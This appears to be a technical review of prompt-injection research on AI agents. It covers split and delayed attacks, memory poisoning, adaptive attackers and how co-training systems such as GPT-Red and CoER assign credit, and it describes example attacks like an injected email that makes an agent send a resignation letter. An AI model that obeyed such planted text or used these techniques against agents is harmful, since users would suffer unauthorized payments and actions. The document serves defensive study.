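Choosing the models with the largest gains overstates the benefit. On the other three models in the table, splitting within one source raised the average success rate only from about 37% to 43%. TAP, another automated attack that also states its goal openly, reached 84.0% on Ministral and outperformed every split version that kept the fragments in one source.

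The researchers also replaced pieces of attacks that had worked with neutral text of the same length. The cue alone never succeeded. With the cue and one fragment, success rates ranged from 0% to 29.3%, depending on the model, the environment and which fragment remained. In ten of the twelve combinations of model and environment, the second fragment alone succeeded more often than the first alone. These results show, as a score for the combined attack would not, that some of the attacks were less evenly divided than the design suggests and that the agent could occasionally guess what was missing.

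Agents completed the user's original task in 49.4% of cases under the single-source split attack. The search rewarded only the attacker's goal, so it did not favor attacks that preserved the user's task. Because that task went unfinished about half the time, a user would have a better chance of noticing something wrong than in the refund case.

### Whether longer attacks are stronger

AgentLAB directly compares one-shot attacks with long-horizon ones. On GPT-5.1, the success rate of task injection rose from 2.08% to 21.5% with the long-horizon version. On Gemini 3, it rose only from 41.0% to 43.1%, and on Claude 4.5 it was 0% for both. These results are consistent with the arithmetic above. Dividing an attack into steps helps most when an agent rejects the open request but accepts the steps, and helps much less when the open request already works fairly often. If the agent reliably refuses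 one essential step, dividing the attack doesn't help at all.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, though. Jiang and colleagues say that long-horizon attacks differ from single-turn ones because the attacker can adapt across several interactions. Their attacker plans the steps, observes the agent's responses and rewrites the text. The gain on GPT-5.1 could come from the extra steps, the extra feedback or both. The same problem affects any comparison based on the number of attack turns, which is a setting in AgentLAB. Each added turn gives the attacker both another step and another chance to react, so a higher success rate with more turns wouldn't show that longer attacks are stronger when their steps are fixed in advance.

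Repeated attempts alone can make an attack much more likely to succeed. In the earlier example, the open request worked 2% of the time and the five-step chain worked 33% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried the open request twenty times would also have about a 33% chance of succeeding at least once ($1 - 0.98^{20}$). If finding the chain took dozens of trial runs, a fair comparison would allow the open request the same number of attempts.

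The SIR experiments show how much an attacker can gain from feedback with only one insertion point, a forum post. An attacker model plants the post, and after a failed attempt another model analyses what went wrong and records a general lesson for later attacks. On 50 tasks with Gemini 3.5 Flash, Xiong and colleagues measured a success rate of 8% without feedback, which rose to 14%, 20% and then 28% over three rounds of feedback. That gain of 20 percentage points is about as large as AgentLAB's gain on GPT-5.1. Adaptation could plausibly have caused all of AgentLAB's gain, but the models and tasks differ, so the comparison doesn't show that it did.

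*Divide and Inject* controls for effort better than AgentLAB does, because it applies the same kind of search to whole and split instructions. Split attacks succeeded 61.4% of the time on average after this search, compared with 5.1% for a fixed version that used fragments and long filler without adaptation. Adaptation without splitting also did much worse than the two combined.

Some of the evidence for attacks in small steps comes from conversations with a malicious user. According to Digital Trends' *Researchers expose a worryingly simple trick to make AI bots go rogue*, a team at EPFL, the Swiss technical university, tested 176 harmful scenarios with STING, a tool that splits a forbidden request into smaller ones over a conversation. In some cases, this made models twice as likely to complete the harmful task. An attacker who plants text can't type the next request and depends on the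 agent opening the next page.

Results on newer models vary with how much the attacker adapts. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* recreated published attacks as handwritten templates and recorded no successes in 140 multi-step attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. If those attempts were independent, the true success rate for such templates could still be about 2%. The original papers reported success rates of 42% to 98%, but mostly for models now retired or for the most vulnerable model each paper tested.

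Attacks that fail as fixed templates can succeed when the attacker adapts them and retries. Xiong and colleagues' fixed, handwritten injection succeeded in 4% of cases on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0% on Gemini 3.5 Flash. With adaptation and up to ten attempts, they reached 24% and 28%, counting only runs in which the agent also finished the user's task. In *Conartist*, Rong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured a 32.12% success rate for an adaptive multi-step attack on a benchmark of 576 tool-use cases, 14.41 percentage points above the strongest competing method. In the staged attacks on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 and Codex with GPT-5.5, Liu and colleagues found at least one working attack for every ordinary run they started from, although their attacker had a full record of that run.

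These experiments show that attacks in several stages can still work on models released in 2026, but not that such attacks are generally stronger than single-step ones given the same effort. On GPT-5.6-Luna, for example, splitting the instruction within one source raised the success rate from 1.2% to 8.6%, or to 14.8% with more filler, but distributing the instruction across tool outputs reduced the rate to zero.

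A measured success rate can also be low because the planted text never reached the agent. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) found a defect in one benchmark that dropped 91% of the planted texts before the agent saw them but still counted each as an attempted attack. With only 9% of texts delivered, a measured success rate of 2% would mean that about 22% of the delivered attacks had worked. Distributed attacks are especially prone to this error because several pieces have to arrive. If the agent never opens the third page of a chain, the run is scored as a failed attack, just as it would be if the agent had read that page and refused the request, so the score alone doesn't show whether the agent resisted.

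## Why the outcome of a long run does not show which step mattered

Training relies on the same kind of score as a benchmark, with the same limitation. Minsky's *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) described the problem using games such as chess and checkers. A program learns at the end whether it won, but the result came from a huge number of decisions and doesn't show how much each one contributed. Minsky asked whether a program that had made a million decisions could give each of them a millionth of the credit. He thought this could work only if the decisions were largely independent.

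Later researchers split the problem in two. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), a work on multi-agent reinforcement learning, describes temporal credit assignment as the difficulty of determining which actions are responsible for a reward, and cites Sutton's dissertation, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (1984). Structural credit assignment is the problem of determining how much each of several agents acting together contributed to a shared result. In *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems*, Agogino and Tumer show that treating each decision as if a separate agent had made it turns the temporal problem into the structural one. Co-training involves both problems, because the defender makes a long sequence of decisions and the attacker may plant several pieces of text that work together.

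### The game

One can write co-training as a game between two players. Once the training software has set the task, the attacker's goal and $n$ insertion points, the attacker moves first and writes the planted pieces:

$$m = (m_1, \dots, m_n) \sim \pi_A(\cdot \mid c)$$

Here $\pi_A$ is the attacker's policy, meaning the probabilities its model assigns to different texts. The context $c$ contains the attacker's goal and whatever the threat model allows the attacker to know about the task. In the simplest version, the attacker has no further move, but in others, such as AgentLAB, it can keep writing during the run.

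The defender then chooses an action at every turn:

$$a_t \sim \pi_D(\cdot \mid h_t), \qquad h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t)$$

The history $h_t$ is everything the defender has read and written so far. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard term "partially observable decision process" for a situation where an agent chooses actions based on its history of observations because it can't see the true state of its environment. Here, the defender can't see the pages it hasn't opened, the real status of a disputed payment or, most importantly, which passages the attacker wrote.

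The run ends at turn $T$, and only then does the software check the result. Let $H$ be 1 if the attacker reached its goal and 0 otherwise, and let $U$ be 1 if the defender finished the user's task. A simple pair of rewards is

$$R_A = H, \qquad R_D = U(1 - H)$$

The defender gets 1 only if it finishes the task and the attack fails. Both players get 0 if the defender abandons the task, so one player's loss is not always the other's gain.

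Pignatelli and colleagues found no agreed mathematical definition of credit, but most methods build on value. The value $V(h_t)$ is the average final reward over all the ways the run might continue from history $h_t$ under the current policies. $Q(h_t, a_t)$ is the same average once the defender has taken action $a_t$. The difference, $Q(h_t, a_t) - V(h_t)$, is the advantage of that action, which a training algorithm would ideally use for each turn.

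### One hijacked run in eight

Suppose the defender attempts the same task eight times, with the same planted text and 40 turns per run. Seven runs succeed and get a reward of 1. The other gets 0 because a false claim leads the agent to make an unauthorized payment, much as in the refund case. Only three of that run's 40 turns carry the attack.

If the true success rate is also seven in eight, a run starts with a 0.875 chance of ending well. The table shows how that chance might fall during the hijacked run, using invented but consistent values.

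| Turn | What the agent did | Chance of a good ending, before and after | Advantage of the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Repeated the claim as its own conclusion | 0.875, then 0.50 | −0.375 |
| 22 | Added the payment to its plan | 0.50, then 0.20 | −0.30 |
| 38 | Made the payment | 0.20, then 0 | −0.20 |
| The other 37 | Ordinary work | No change | 0 |

The three losses add up to −0.875, which is the actual reward minus the reward expected at the start. GRPO uses only the eight final rewards. Their mean is 0.875 and their standard deviation is about 0.33, so each successful run has an advantage of about +0.38 and the hijacked run about −2.65. GRPO applies −2.65 to all 40 turns of the hijacked run. Turn 22 gets the same penalty as turn 23, where the agent may have only looked up an order correctly. Without the division by the standard deviation, the penalty would be −0.875 per turn.

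This is less damaging for actions that appear in every run, because their credit and blame cancel out. If all eight runs begin by opening the same file, that action receives +0.38 seven times and −2.65 once, which adds up to zero apart from rounding. The same cancellation can hide a mistake. If the agent accepted the false claim in all eight runs but paid in only one, accepting the claim also gets a total of zero.

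The errors are larger for choices that vary between runs. Suppose the agent sorts some search results by date in four runs and by price in the other four, and the order has no effect on the outcome. If the hijacked run sorted by date, the four date runs receive a total of about −1.51 and the four price runs about +1.51, so training makes sorting by price more likely. In another group the hijacked run may have sorted by price, so the errors average out over enough groups. Until then, each irrelevant choice adds noise, and a longer run contains more of them. Zhang estimates, from a scaling argument rather than a measurement, that with 100 turns and a success-or-failure reward, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times worse than in a single-turn task.

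There are 9,880 ways to choose three turns out of 40, so identifying the three that mattered takes about 13 bits of information, and a success-or-failure result provides at most one. Minsky quotes Allen Newell, another early AI researcher, who thought it very unlikely that a program could learn from wins, losses and draws alone in any reasonable time, and wanted each game to yield much more information. In current research on agents, *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,547 papers and found a common pattern in which a single reward or pass mark becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and researchers respond by scoring individual steps.

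An agent can also be rewarded for a bad decision through luck. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, imagines a board position that a player knows from long experience to lead to a loss 90% of the time. In one game, the player reaches this position from an unfamiliar one and happens to win. A method that learns only from final results associates the unfamiliar position with winning. Similarly, an agent that accepts an attacker's claim is still rewarded if the attack does no harm only because the payment tool was down.

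Reading the transcripts won't always show which step mattered either. Zhang proves that a text record can leave open even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent checks a payment in half of its runs, depending on some detail missing from the record, and every run succeeds. Perhaps the runs with a check would have failed without it, and the others would have succeeded either way. Always checking would then succeed 100% of the time and never checking 50%. Or perhaps the runs without a check would have failed with one, and the others would have succeeded either way. Always checking would then succeed 50% of the time and never checking 100%. The records are identical in both cases. To find out which is true, someone would have to restore the exact situation before the decision and try the other action.

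### An attacker that almost never succeeds

The attacker faces a different difficulty, because most of its rewards are zero. Suppose its goal requires five stages, and each stage works in 40% of the runs that reach it. The whole attack succeeds with probability $0.4^5$, or about 1%. The attacker writes a text for each of eight runs, and GRPO compares the results. The chance that none of the eight succeeds is

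$$(1 - 0.4^5)^8 \approx 0.92$$

In 92% of groups, then, all eight rewards are zero and the attacker learns nothing. About 98% of groups ($1 - 0.6^8$) contain at least one run that got past the first stage, and nearly all of these also contain a run that failed there. The attacker therefore had examples of both success and failure at the first stage to compare, but the outcome reward doesn't distinguish between them.

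About one group in thirteen contains a success. If exactly one of the eight texts succeeds, it gets +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. A text that worked for four stages and failed at the fifth gets the same −0.38 as one the defender ignored completely. These near misses make up about 1.5% of runs, compared with 1.0% for successes.

The outcome reward also makes improvement at a single stage hard to detect. If an attacker doubled its success rate at the first stage, from 40% to 80%, the share of groups without a success would fall only from 92% to 85%. Larger groups help, but at the original 40% rate, about 52% of groups of 64 runs would still contain no success, and the attacker would need 224 runs to have a 90% chance of at least one. A reward for partial progress would provide feedback on the early stages, although the attacker might then learn to pass those stages without ever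 reaching its goal.

This problem also affects the defender, which can only learn to resist attacks it encounters. If the attacker rarely learns anything from five-stage attacks but often succeeds with one-stage attacks, training will lead it to use one-stage attacks more often, and the defender will rarely train against five-stage attacks.

### Discounting over long runs

Many reinforcement learning methods give less weight to rewards that arrive later. Pignatelli and colleagues define the return from turn $t$ as

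$$Z_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t} r_k$$

where $r_k$ is the reward at turn $k$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward that arrives 40 turns after an action counts for 67% of its full size, and one that arrives 200 turns later counts for 13%.

Discounting weights the turns of a run differently, but only by how close they are to the end. If the penalty for the hijacked run arrives at turn 40, that turn gets all of it, even if the agent was only writing its report. Turn 6, the most damaging turn in the table, gets about 71%. In a delayed attack the important mistake often comes early, so discounting often penalizes later turns more than the mistake itself.

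Discounting also changes which attacks are worth learning. If success earns a reward of 1 and the discount is 0.99 per turn, a text that works immediately but only 15% of the time has an expected value of 0.15, while one that always works after 200 turns has a value of only 0.13. An attacker trained this way would tend to abandon the slow attacks that the defender needs to practise against.

The effect of a discount also depends on whether it applies to each turn or each token. A discount of 0.99 per token would leave about 0.004% of the reward after 1,000 tokens, and a single turn can be longer than that. Agogino and Tumer explain that a task with no end needs a discount to keep the sum of rewards finite, and they leave it out for runs of fixed length. Leaving it out here ($\gamma = 1$) removes the preference for recent turns, but every turn then has the same return again.

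### Dividing credit among several planted pieces

In a distributed attack, credit has to be split between pieces of text that may have no effect alone. Let $v(S)$ be the chance that the attack succeeds when only the pieces in the set $S$ are present, and let $N$ be the set of all the pieces. An obvious test is to remove one piece, run the agent again and see how much the success rate falls:

$$\text{removal credit of piece } i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

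Agogino and Tumer call the equivalent measure for a team of agents the difference utility. With this measure, an agent can raise its own score only by raising the team's, and the subtraction removes much of the noise that the other agents cause.

With two pieces, however, the credit each one gets depends on how they work together. If the attack needs both, as when one file names a document and another names the recipient, removing either piece stops the attack. Each piece then gets full credit, and the credits add up to 2 for a single success. If either piece is enough, as when the attacker has planted the same false claim in two places, removing one changes nothing because the other still works. Neither piece then gets any credit, even though they caused the attack.

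The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, avoids both results. It imagines adding the pieces one at a time, records how much each raises the success rate when it arrives, and averages over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the pieces in $S$ come before piece $i$. Two pieces can arrive in only two orders. If the attack needs both, the second to arrive completes it and gets a credit of 1. If either is enough, the first to arrive gets it. Each piece averages ½ in both cases.

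| | The attack needs both pieces | Either piece is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Success with one piece | 0 | 1 |
| Success with both pieces | 1 | 1 |
| Removal credit for each piece | 1 | 0 |
| Total removal credit | 2 | 0 |
| Shapley share of each piece | ½ | ½ |
| Total of Shapley shares | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley shares always add up to the effect of the complete attack, and a piece that never makes a difference gets nothing. But the shares are the same whether the attack needs both pieces or works with either one. The difference matters to a defender, who can stop the first kind of attack by ignoring one piece but has to resist both pieces to stop the second. Removal credit does distinguish the two cases, even though its totals are wrong.

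Adding a third piece can make the shares unequal. Suppose the attack needs a cue telling the agent to combine what it has read, plus at least one of two interchangeable fragments. The cue completes the attack in four of the six possible orders, so its share is ⅔, while each fragment completes it in one order and gets ⅙. Removing one piece at a time would instead give the cue 1 and each fragment 0.

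An exact Shapley calculation requires the success rate for each of the $2^n$ combinations of $n$ pieces, so every additional piece doubles the number of combinations. Ten pieces have 1,024 combinations and twenty have more than a million. Each combination needs repeated runs, because an agent may fall for an attack on one attempt and resist it on the next. Estimating a success rate near 50% to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 runs. At 100 runs per combination, assigning credit for one ten-piece attack takes 102,400 runs. At Zhang's figure of 131,000 tokens per run, the agent would process about 13 billion tokens. Removing one piece at a time needs only 11 combinations, or 1,100 runs.

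Deleting a piece from an old transcript is not a substitute for running the agent again, because the agent might have opened different pages or called different tools without it. When the removal test is applied to the defender's own turns, something must also replace the removed action, because the run can't continue without one. Agogino and Tumer use a null action that ends the run and gives no further reward. A refusal, or an action drawn from the defender's usual behaviour, could be used instead. Each choice measures something different, so a credit figure is clear only when reported with the action used for comparison.

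### Harm after the episode ends

All of these calculations assume that the harm happens before the software calculates the reward. Chen and colleagues distinguish an episode, one complete attempt at a task, from a session, a continuous period of interaction with the agent. Training usually uses episodes, and the return defined above adds up rewards only up to turn $T$. Pignatelli and colleagues describe the end of an episode as an absorbing state, which the agent can't leave and in which every further reward is zero.

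A persistent attack exploits that boundary. Suppose the agent saves an attacker's claim to memory in three of eight runs, and all eight finish the user's task with no visible harm. Every reward is 1, so the defender learns nothing about the three mistakes. Ma and colleagues' memory attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 would look like this in training.

The effect can also be worse than no learning. If one of the clean runs runs out of turns while verifying the claim, it gets a reward of 0 and an advantage of −2.65. The other seven runs get +0.38, including the three in which the agent saved the claim. Training then makes saving the claim slightly more likely and careful checking less likely.

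When the poisoned memory causes harm in a later episode, the penalty applies to the defender's actions in that episode. The defender may learn to use its memory more carefully, but it receives no penalty for having saved the claim. The attacker has a similar problem. A text that would cause harm next week earns a reward of 0 today, the same as a text that failed, so the attacker learns to write only attacks that finish within the episode.

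Developers choose where a training episode ends. Chen and colleagues note that one episode can span several sessions if the agent's state carries over between them, so developers could join the two sessions and score them together. The later harm would then reduce the reward for the earlier decision. But the combined run would have more innocent turns between the mistake and the harm, which would worsen the earlier problems with equal credit and discounting. An attacker outside the training system could also wait longer than any episode length the developers choose.

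### Credit when the opponent is also learning

Even an accurate credit estimate has a limited life in co-training. Zhang makes the reason clear by defining credit as a comparison:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau^{a}) - R(\tau^{a'}) \mid z, \rho\right]$$

This is the average difference in final reward between taking action $a$ and taking a reference action $a'$ in the same situation $z$. The symbol $\rho$ covers everything that determines the rest of the run and its score, including the policy that chooses the later actions. The credit may change if $\rho$ changes. Agogino and Tumer warn of the same problem in methods that judge an action by all the rewards that follow it, because the action may have a very different value if later actions change.

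In co-training, $\rho$ includes the opponent. In the earlier example of a five-stage attack, a text that gets past the first stage has a $0.4^4$, or about 2.6%, chance of getting past the remaining four. If the defender then learns to refuse the final action more often, so that the last stage works 4% of the time instead of 40%, that chance falls to about 0.26%. Passing the first stage is now worth a tenth of what it was, although the same text still passes it just as often.

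The credit for a defender's step can change sign as the attacker adapts. If checking every disputed refund with the payment processor prevents a hijack in 12% of runs and makes the agent run out of turns in 2%, the check's credit is about +0.10 per run. As the defender learns to make the check, false refund claims earn the attacker fewer rewards, and it switches to other attacks. The check now prevents no hijacks but still uses up turns, so its credit falls to −0.02 and training gradually removes it. False refund claims then begin to work again. Each estimate was accurate only for the attacks in use at the time.

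A single learner can reduce noise by averaging over more runs, but here the opponent changes while those runs are being collected. If an attack has five stages and each succeeds 40% of the time, the attacker will typically go through about twelve groups of runs without a success before it gets one. The defender also gets rewards for completing tasks, so it may update its policy after each of those groups, and the attacker's first success may come against a different policy from the one it started against.

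GRPO avoids part of this problem by comparing runs from the same group, all against the current version of the opponent. PPO is more vulnerable because its baseline model learns from earlier runs and may still predict results against an older version of the opponent. A saved estimate of which planted piece mattered, or which turn was a mistake, can go out of date in the same way. Developers can keep these estimates valid by holding one player fixed while the other trains, but the estimates become unreliable once the fixed player starts learning again.

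## How current co-training systems reward the two sides

Developers can avoid many of these credit problems by training on simpler attacks. If planted text enters a run in one place and the harm follows soon after, a single reward at the end is a reasonable guide to what worked. The five systems described here mostly train on attacks of this kind. Only one rewards the attacker for delay, and none rewards it for splitting an attack across several places.

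OpenAI built two of the systems. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red, whose attacks OpenAI used to harden its GPT-5.6 model. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an earlier attacker used against its browser agent. The other three systems are academic. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker write into several tool outputs during one run. *CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) searches for attacks that take effect late. RETA, the method in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), collects attacks on a fixed model and then trains a defender on them.

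| System | Where the attacker can write | What raises the attacker's score | Rewards delay | Rewards division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red | One tool response or one set of files | A valid attack that reaches its goal | No | No |
| Atlas attacker | One email in the published example | A successful attack | Not described | Not described |
| CoER | Several tool outputs, once each | Reaching the goal at any attempt | No | No |
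| CoDeL | One tool output | Success and a longer delay | Yes | No |
| RETA | Selected tool outputs | Success with an unfamiliar strategy | No | No |

### One insertion point and a resumed run

GPT-Red trains together with a set of defender models. Each round has seven steps:

1. The software picks a task, with its conversation and files, and one of the defender models.
2. It picks an insertion point, usually a tool call, and a goal for the attacker, such as deleting the whole file system. It also gives the attacker some information about the task, such as the user's last message.
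3. The attacker drafts attacks and tries them on the defender, then submits one. The software discards the defender's trial runs.
4. The software checks that the submitted attack is valid. An invalid attack earns 0.
5. It inserts the attack and resumes the defender's run from that point.
6. It checks whether the attacker reached its goal and whether the defender finished the user's task, and calculates the rewards.
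7. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates both models.

The attacker may change one tool response or a set of files that carry no special authority, such as downloaded market reports, but not the file that holds the user's standing instructions. If it plants a single piece of text, the removal test and the Shapley value both credit that piece with the attack's whole effect. An attacker that can edit several files could spread an instruction across them, but it would earn no more reward than by putting the whole instruction in one file.

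When the run resumes from the insertion point, the final reward no longer has to cover the turns before it. If the planted text enters a 40-turn run at turn 35, the defender chooses new actions only from that turn on, so the reward has to cover about six turns instead of 40. If the text enters at turn 5, the reward still has to cover about 36. Resuming doesn't reduce the number of turns after the agent reads the text, which are the source of the difficulty in a delayed attack. The description of the algorithm doesn't give the length of the defender's runs, so it isn't clear how much resuming usually helps.

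Because the software discards the trial runs, the defender learns only from the submitted attack. The attacker can still use the trials to improve its drafts, and it sometimes sees everything the defender did and the probability the defender assigned to each token. If a draft got the defender as far as the last step, the attacker can revise only the part that failed, whereas an outcome reward would score that near miss as 0. Some of the credit assignment therefore happens as the attacker reads the trial runs, before training changes any weights. But the attacker's own attempt gets longer, because it may write and test many drafts before submitting one, and a single reward covers all of that work.

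Giving invalid attacks a reward of 0 keeps the attacker from succeeding by unrealistic means, such as rewriting parts of a tool's output that no outsider could control. But an invalid attack that would have worked then gets the same reward as a valid one that the defender ignored.

The attacker gets the same reward whether its attack causes harm on the next turn or twenty turns later, and the immediate attack is probably easier to find. Delayed attacks can still occur. In one published example, a planted search result contains false payment details, and the agent copies them into the document the user asked for.

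Rewarding an attacker only for success can also lead it to repeat one trick. In early experiments with a single defender, Wallace and colleagues often saw the attacker settle on a narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders with different weaknesses helped. When they trained an attacker against nine frozen models, attacks that beat one model didn't always beat the others, which suggests the attacker was adjusting to each. Over a long training run, the attacker also moved from blunt attempts to override the defender's instructions to text that imitates the defender's private reasoning. A defender that reads such text may treat it as a conclusion it has already reached. In the refund case, the agent had to adopt the false claim in its own words before acting on it, a step that imitation reasoning can make unnecessary.

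The changing defender seems to have disrupted the attacker's training less than it could have. Later versions of the attacker beat earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender, so the attacker wasn't just replacing old skills with new ones. An attacker trained against a fixed defender became good mainly against that defender.

### What GPT-Red's results on GPT-5.6 measure

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on attacks that GPT-Red had generated, alongside its other training, but did not use it as a defender in this loop. They ranked a set of attacks by how often each worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held back some datasets and the whole field of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 scored above 50% for robustness on every held-out set, with a high of 89%. Label errors make 100% unattainable on some sets, but the scores still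 leave room for many successful attacks.

In a separate exercise, GPT-Red attacked each recent OpenAI model in scenarios from the public competition described earlier. It could use trial runs, and the models had none of the extra safeguards used in OpenAI's products. Its success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%. None of the human attacks from the competition succeeded against GPT-5.6 after the researchers corrected one grading error.

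The 4% figure is an average over attempts, so an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 34% chance of succeeding at least once. Each scenario in the competition also had only one insertion point. The result is therefore good evidence that GPT-5.6 resists text that an attacker has refined against it and planted in one place, but much weaker evidence that it resists a false claim it carries through several sessions or an instruction split among files.

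Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on multi-turn attacks and plan to add more. But they use "multi-turn" to mean attacks built up over a conversation, and more training on those wouldn't necessarily help against delayed or distributed attacks.

### Long workflows and the Atlas attacker

The browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas reads web pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. OpenAI trained an attacker against it with reinforcement learning and let the attacker test each draft injection in a simulator. The simulator runs the agent on the planted text and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revises the text and repeats the test several times before submitting a final version. An outside attacker would have less information, because OpenAI doesn't show users the agent's full reasoning.

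OpenAI says it uses reinforcement learning partly because the result of an attack is delayed. Sending an email or moving money through a browser takes many steps, and the attacker learns only later whether it worked. Reinforcement learning can use a delayed reward, but when successes are rare, most groups of runs teach the attacker nothing, as in the earlier five-stage example. The simulator helps, as trial runs help GPT-Red, because the record of a failed run shows how far the attack got. OpenAI doesn't describe any further method for dividing the reward among the steps, or the reward it uses to train the browser agent on the attacks.

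In the published example, the attacker plants an email in the user's inbox. The user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While working on this task, the agent opens the email, follows the instructions in it and sends the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead of writing the reply.

This isn't a delayed attack, because the time passes before the agent reads the email, not after. The resignation letter follows from instructions the agent has just read, and the record contains one insertion point and, judging by the description, one bad decision. Because the agent abandons its task, the user can also notice this attack more easily than the refund attack.

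OpenAI also says the attacker can steer the agent through harmful workflows of tens or even hundreds of steps. The post gives no figures for this claim, such as how many attacks were that long, how often they succeeded or how many turns passed before the first harmful action.

Even if the claim is accurate, a long harmful workflow doesn't necessarily pose a hard credit assignment problem. An agent might accept a planted task immediately and then spend a hundred steps on it, just as it would on a task from the user. Nearly all the blame would then belong to the decision to accept. If the agent instead decided anew at each of the hundred steps whether to refuse, it would have to comply about 99.3% of the time at each step for the workflow to succeed half the time ($0.993^{100} \approx 0.5$). The number of steps alone doesn't distinguish between these cases.

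### Several attempts in one run

CoER lets the attacker write more than once during a task. The researchers mark several places in the task's tool outputs, and when the defender reaches one, the run pauses while the attacker writes text to insert there. Before writing, the attacker sees the defender's visible actions, its own earlier texts and whether it has reached its goal yet, but not the defender's private reasoning.

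In practice, these texts are closer to repeated attempts than to stages of one attack, although an early text could in principle prepare the way for a later one. Each pursues the same goal, and the software stops inserting text once the attacker reaches that goal. After a failure, the attacker is instructed to try a completely different approach. In one shopping task, the defender ignored the first text and decided to search more widely, so the attacker's next text presented the search results as incomplete and a harmful action as the way to get the rest. The attacker adapted this second text to the defender's last action, but the text didn't depend on the first one.

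Feedback made the attempts more effective. With up to three texts per run, the trained attacker succeeded against an untrained defender in 38.8% of cases. When Zhang and colleagues removed the record of the run and the attacker's earlier attempts, the rate fell to 29.6%.

All rewards come at the end of the run. The attacker gets 1 if it reached its goal at any point, 0.05 if it failed but wrote every text in the required format, and 0 otherwise. The defender gets 1 if it finished the user's task safely, −0.2 if it stayed safe but didn't finish, and −1 if the attack succeeded. A run lasts at most 20 defender turns.

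Such rewards are too sparse for an untrained attacker to learn from, so the researchers first trained it to imitate successful attacks by two stronger models. They collected 3,995 successful runs containing 11,655 attacker texts, removed duplicates, and trained the attacker to imitate all the remaining texts. About two thirds of the 11,655 came before the last text in their run, so many were probably failed attempts. Imitating them may still be useful, because the attacker also learns how to revise after a failure. But this training gives an attempt that achieved nothing the same weight as the one that worked. The same problem can occur in reinforcement learning, where a text in the wrong format can share the reward for a later success.

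CoER does try to credit the turns of a run separately. Each player has a critic, a model that predicts the final reward before each token the player writes. If the prediction drops after an action, the action gets a negative advantage. The 40-turn table in the previous section uses the same method, with invented values instead of a critic's estimates. A change in the prediction also affects the advantages of earlier tokens, with a weight that is multiplied by 0.95 for each token of distance. The weight is 36% at 20 tokens back and 0.6% at 100. Tool outputs don't count toward the distance.

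Training therefore penalizes an early mistake properly only if the critic's prediction falls soon after it. Suppose the defender accepts a false claim at turn 6 and the critic's prediction doesn't fall until the payment at turn 38. By then the defender has probably written thousands of tokens, so almost none of the penalty reaches turn 6.

One comparison suggests that a critic still helps. Zhang and colleagues trained defenders on the same fixed attacks with PPO, which uses a critic, and with GRPO, which gives a whole run the same advantage. Adaptive attacks succeeded 31.0% of the time against the PPO defender, 39.8% against the GRPO defender, and 41.3% against the untrained model. The comparison is imperfect because the GRPO defender came from an earlier point in training and each of its training steps took seven to eight times as long.

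After co-training, the researchers added a third stage. They ran the trained attackers against two stronger models, kept the runs in which those models finished the task safely, and trained the defender to imitate those runs. The table shows attack success rates for the original 9-billion-parameter model and after each later stage. The first row is an average over three evaluations, and each of the other rows comes from a single evaluation. Task length is the number of tool calls the original model made when it was not under attack.

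| Test | Original model | After co-training | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive attacks, all tasks | 41.3% | 25.8% | 0.2% |
| Tasks with up to 3 tool calls | 24.9% | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| Tasks with 4 to 7 tool calls | 48.6% | 29.7% | 0.3% |
| Tasks with 8 or more tool calls | 55.6% | 39.7% | 0.5% |
| AgentLAB task injection | 37.4% | 15.8% | 14.1% |

Co-training cut the attack success rate by about 52% on short tasks, 39% on medium ones and 28% on long ones. A weaker training signal in long runs could explain the smaller reduction on long tasks, but so could other differences between the tasks. For example, longer tasks may give the attacker more places to write. Zhang and colleagues warn that their figures don't isolate the effect of length.

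The imitation stage nearly eliminated the remaining successful attacks, and it doesn't depend on credit assignment. A recorded run shows the defender what to do at every turn, so there is no need to work out which action earned the reward. But the method needs teacher models that already resist the attacks. Of the two used here, the adaptive attacks succeeded 0.4% of the time against GLM-5.2 and 5.1% of the time against DeepSeek V4 Pro.

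Co-training still contributed to the final result. In one set of tests, attacks succeeded 15.0% of the time against a defender trained without co-training, by imitating teacher runs recorded under fixed attacks. The rate fell to 6.0% when the teachers had instead faced the co-trained attackers, and to 0.25% when imitation also started from the co-trained defender.

Imitation helped less against AgentLAB's task injection, the chain attack described earlier. With GPT-5.4 writing the attacks, it lowered their success rate only from 15.8% to 14.1%. The attacks in the other rows came from an attacker that CoER had trained, so the near-zero rates partly reflect the defender's familiarity with that attacker. AgentLAB's attacks came from a different attacker and had goals the defender hadn't seen in training, so the chain of steps may not be why they were harder to resist.

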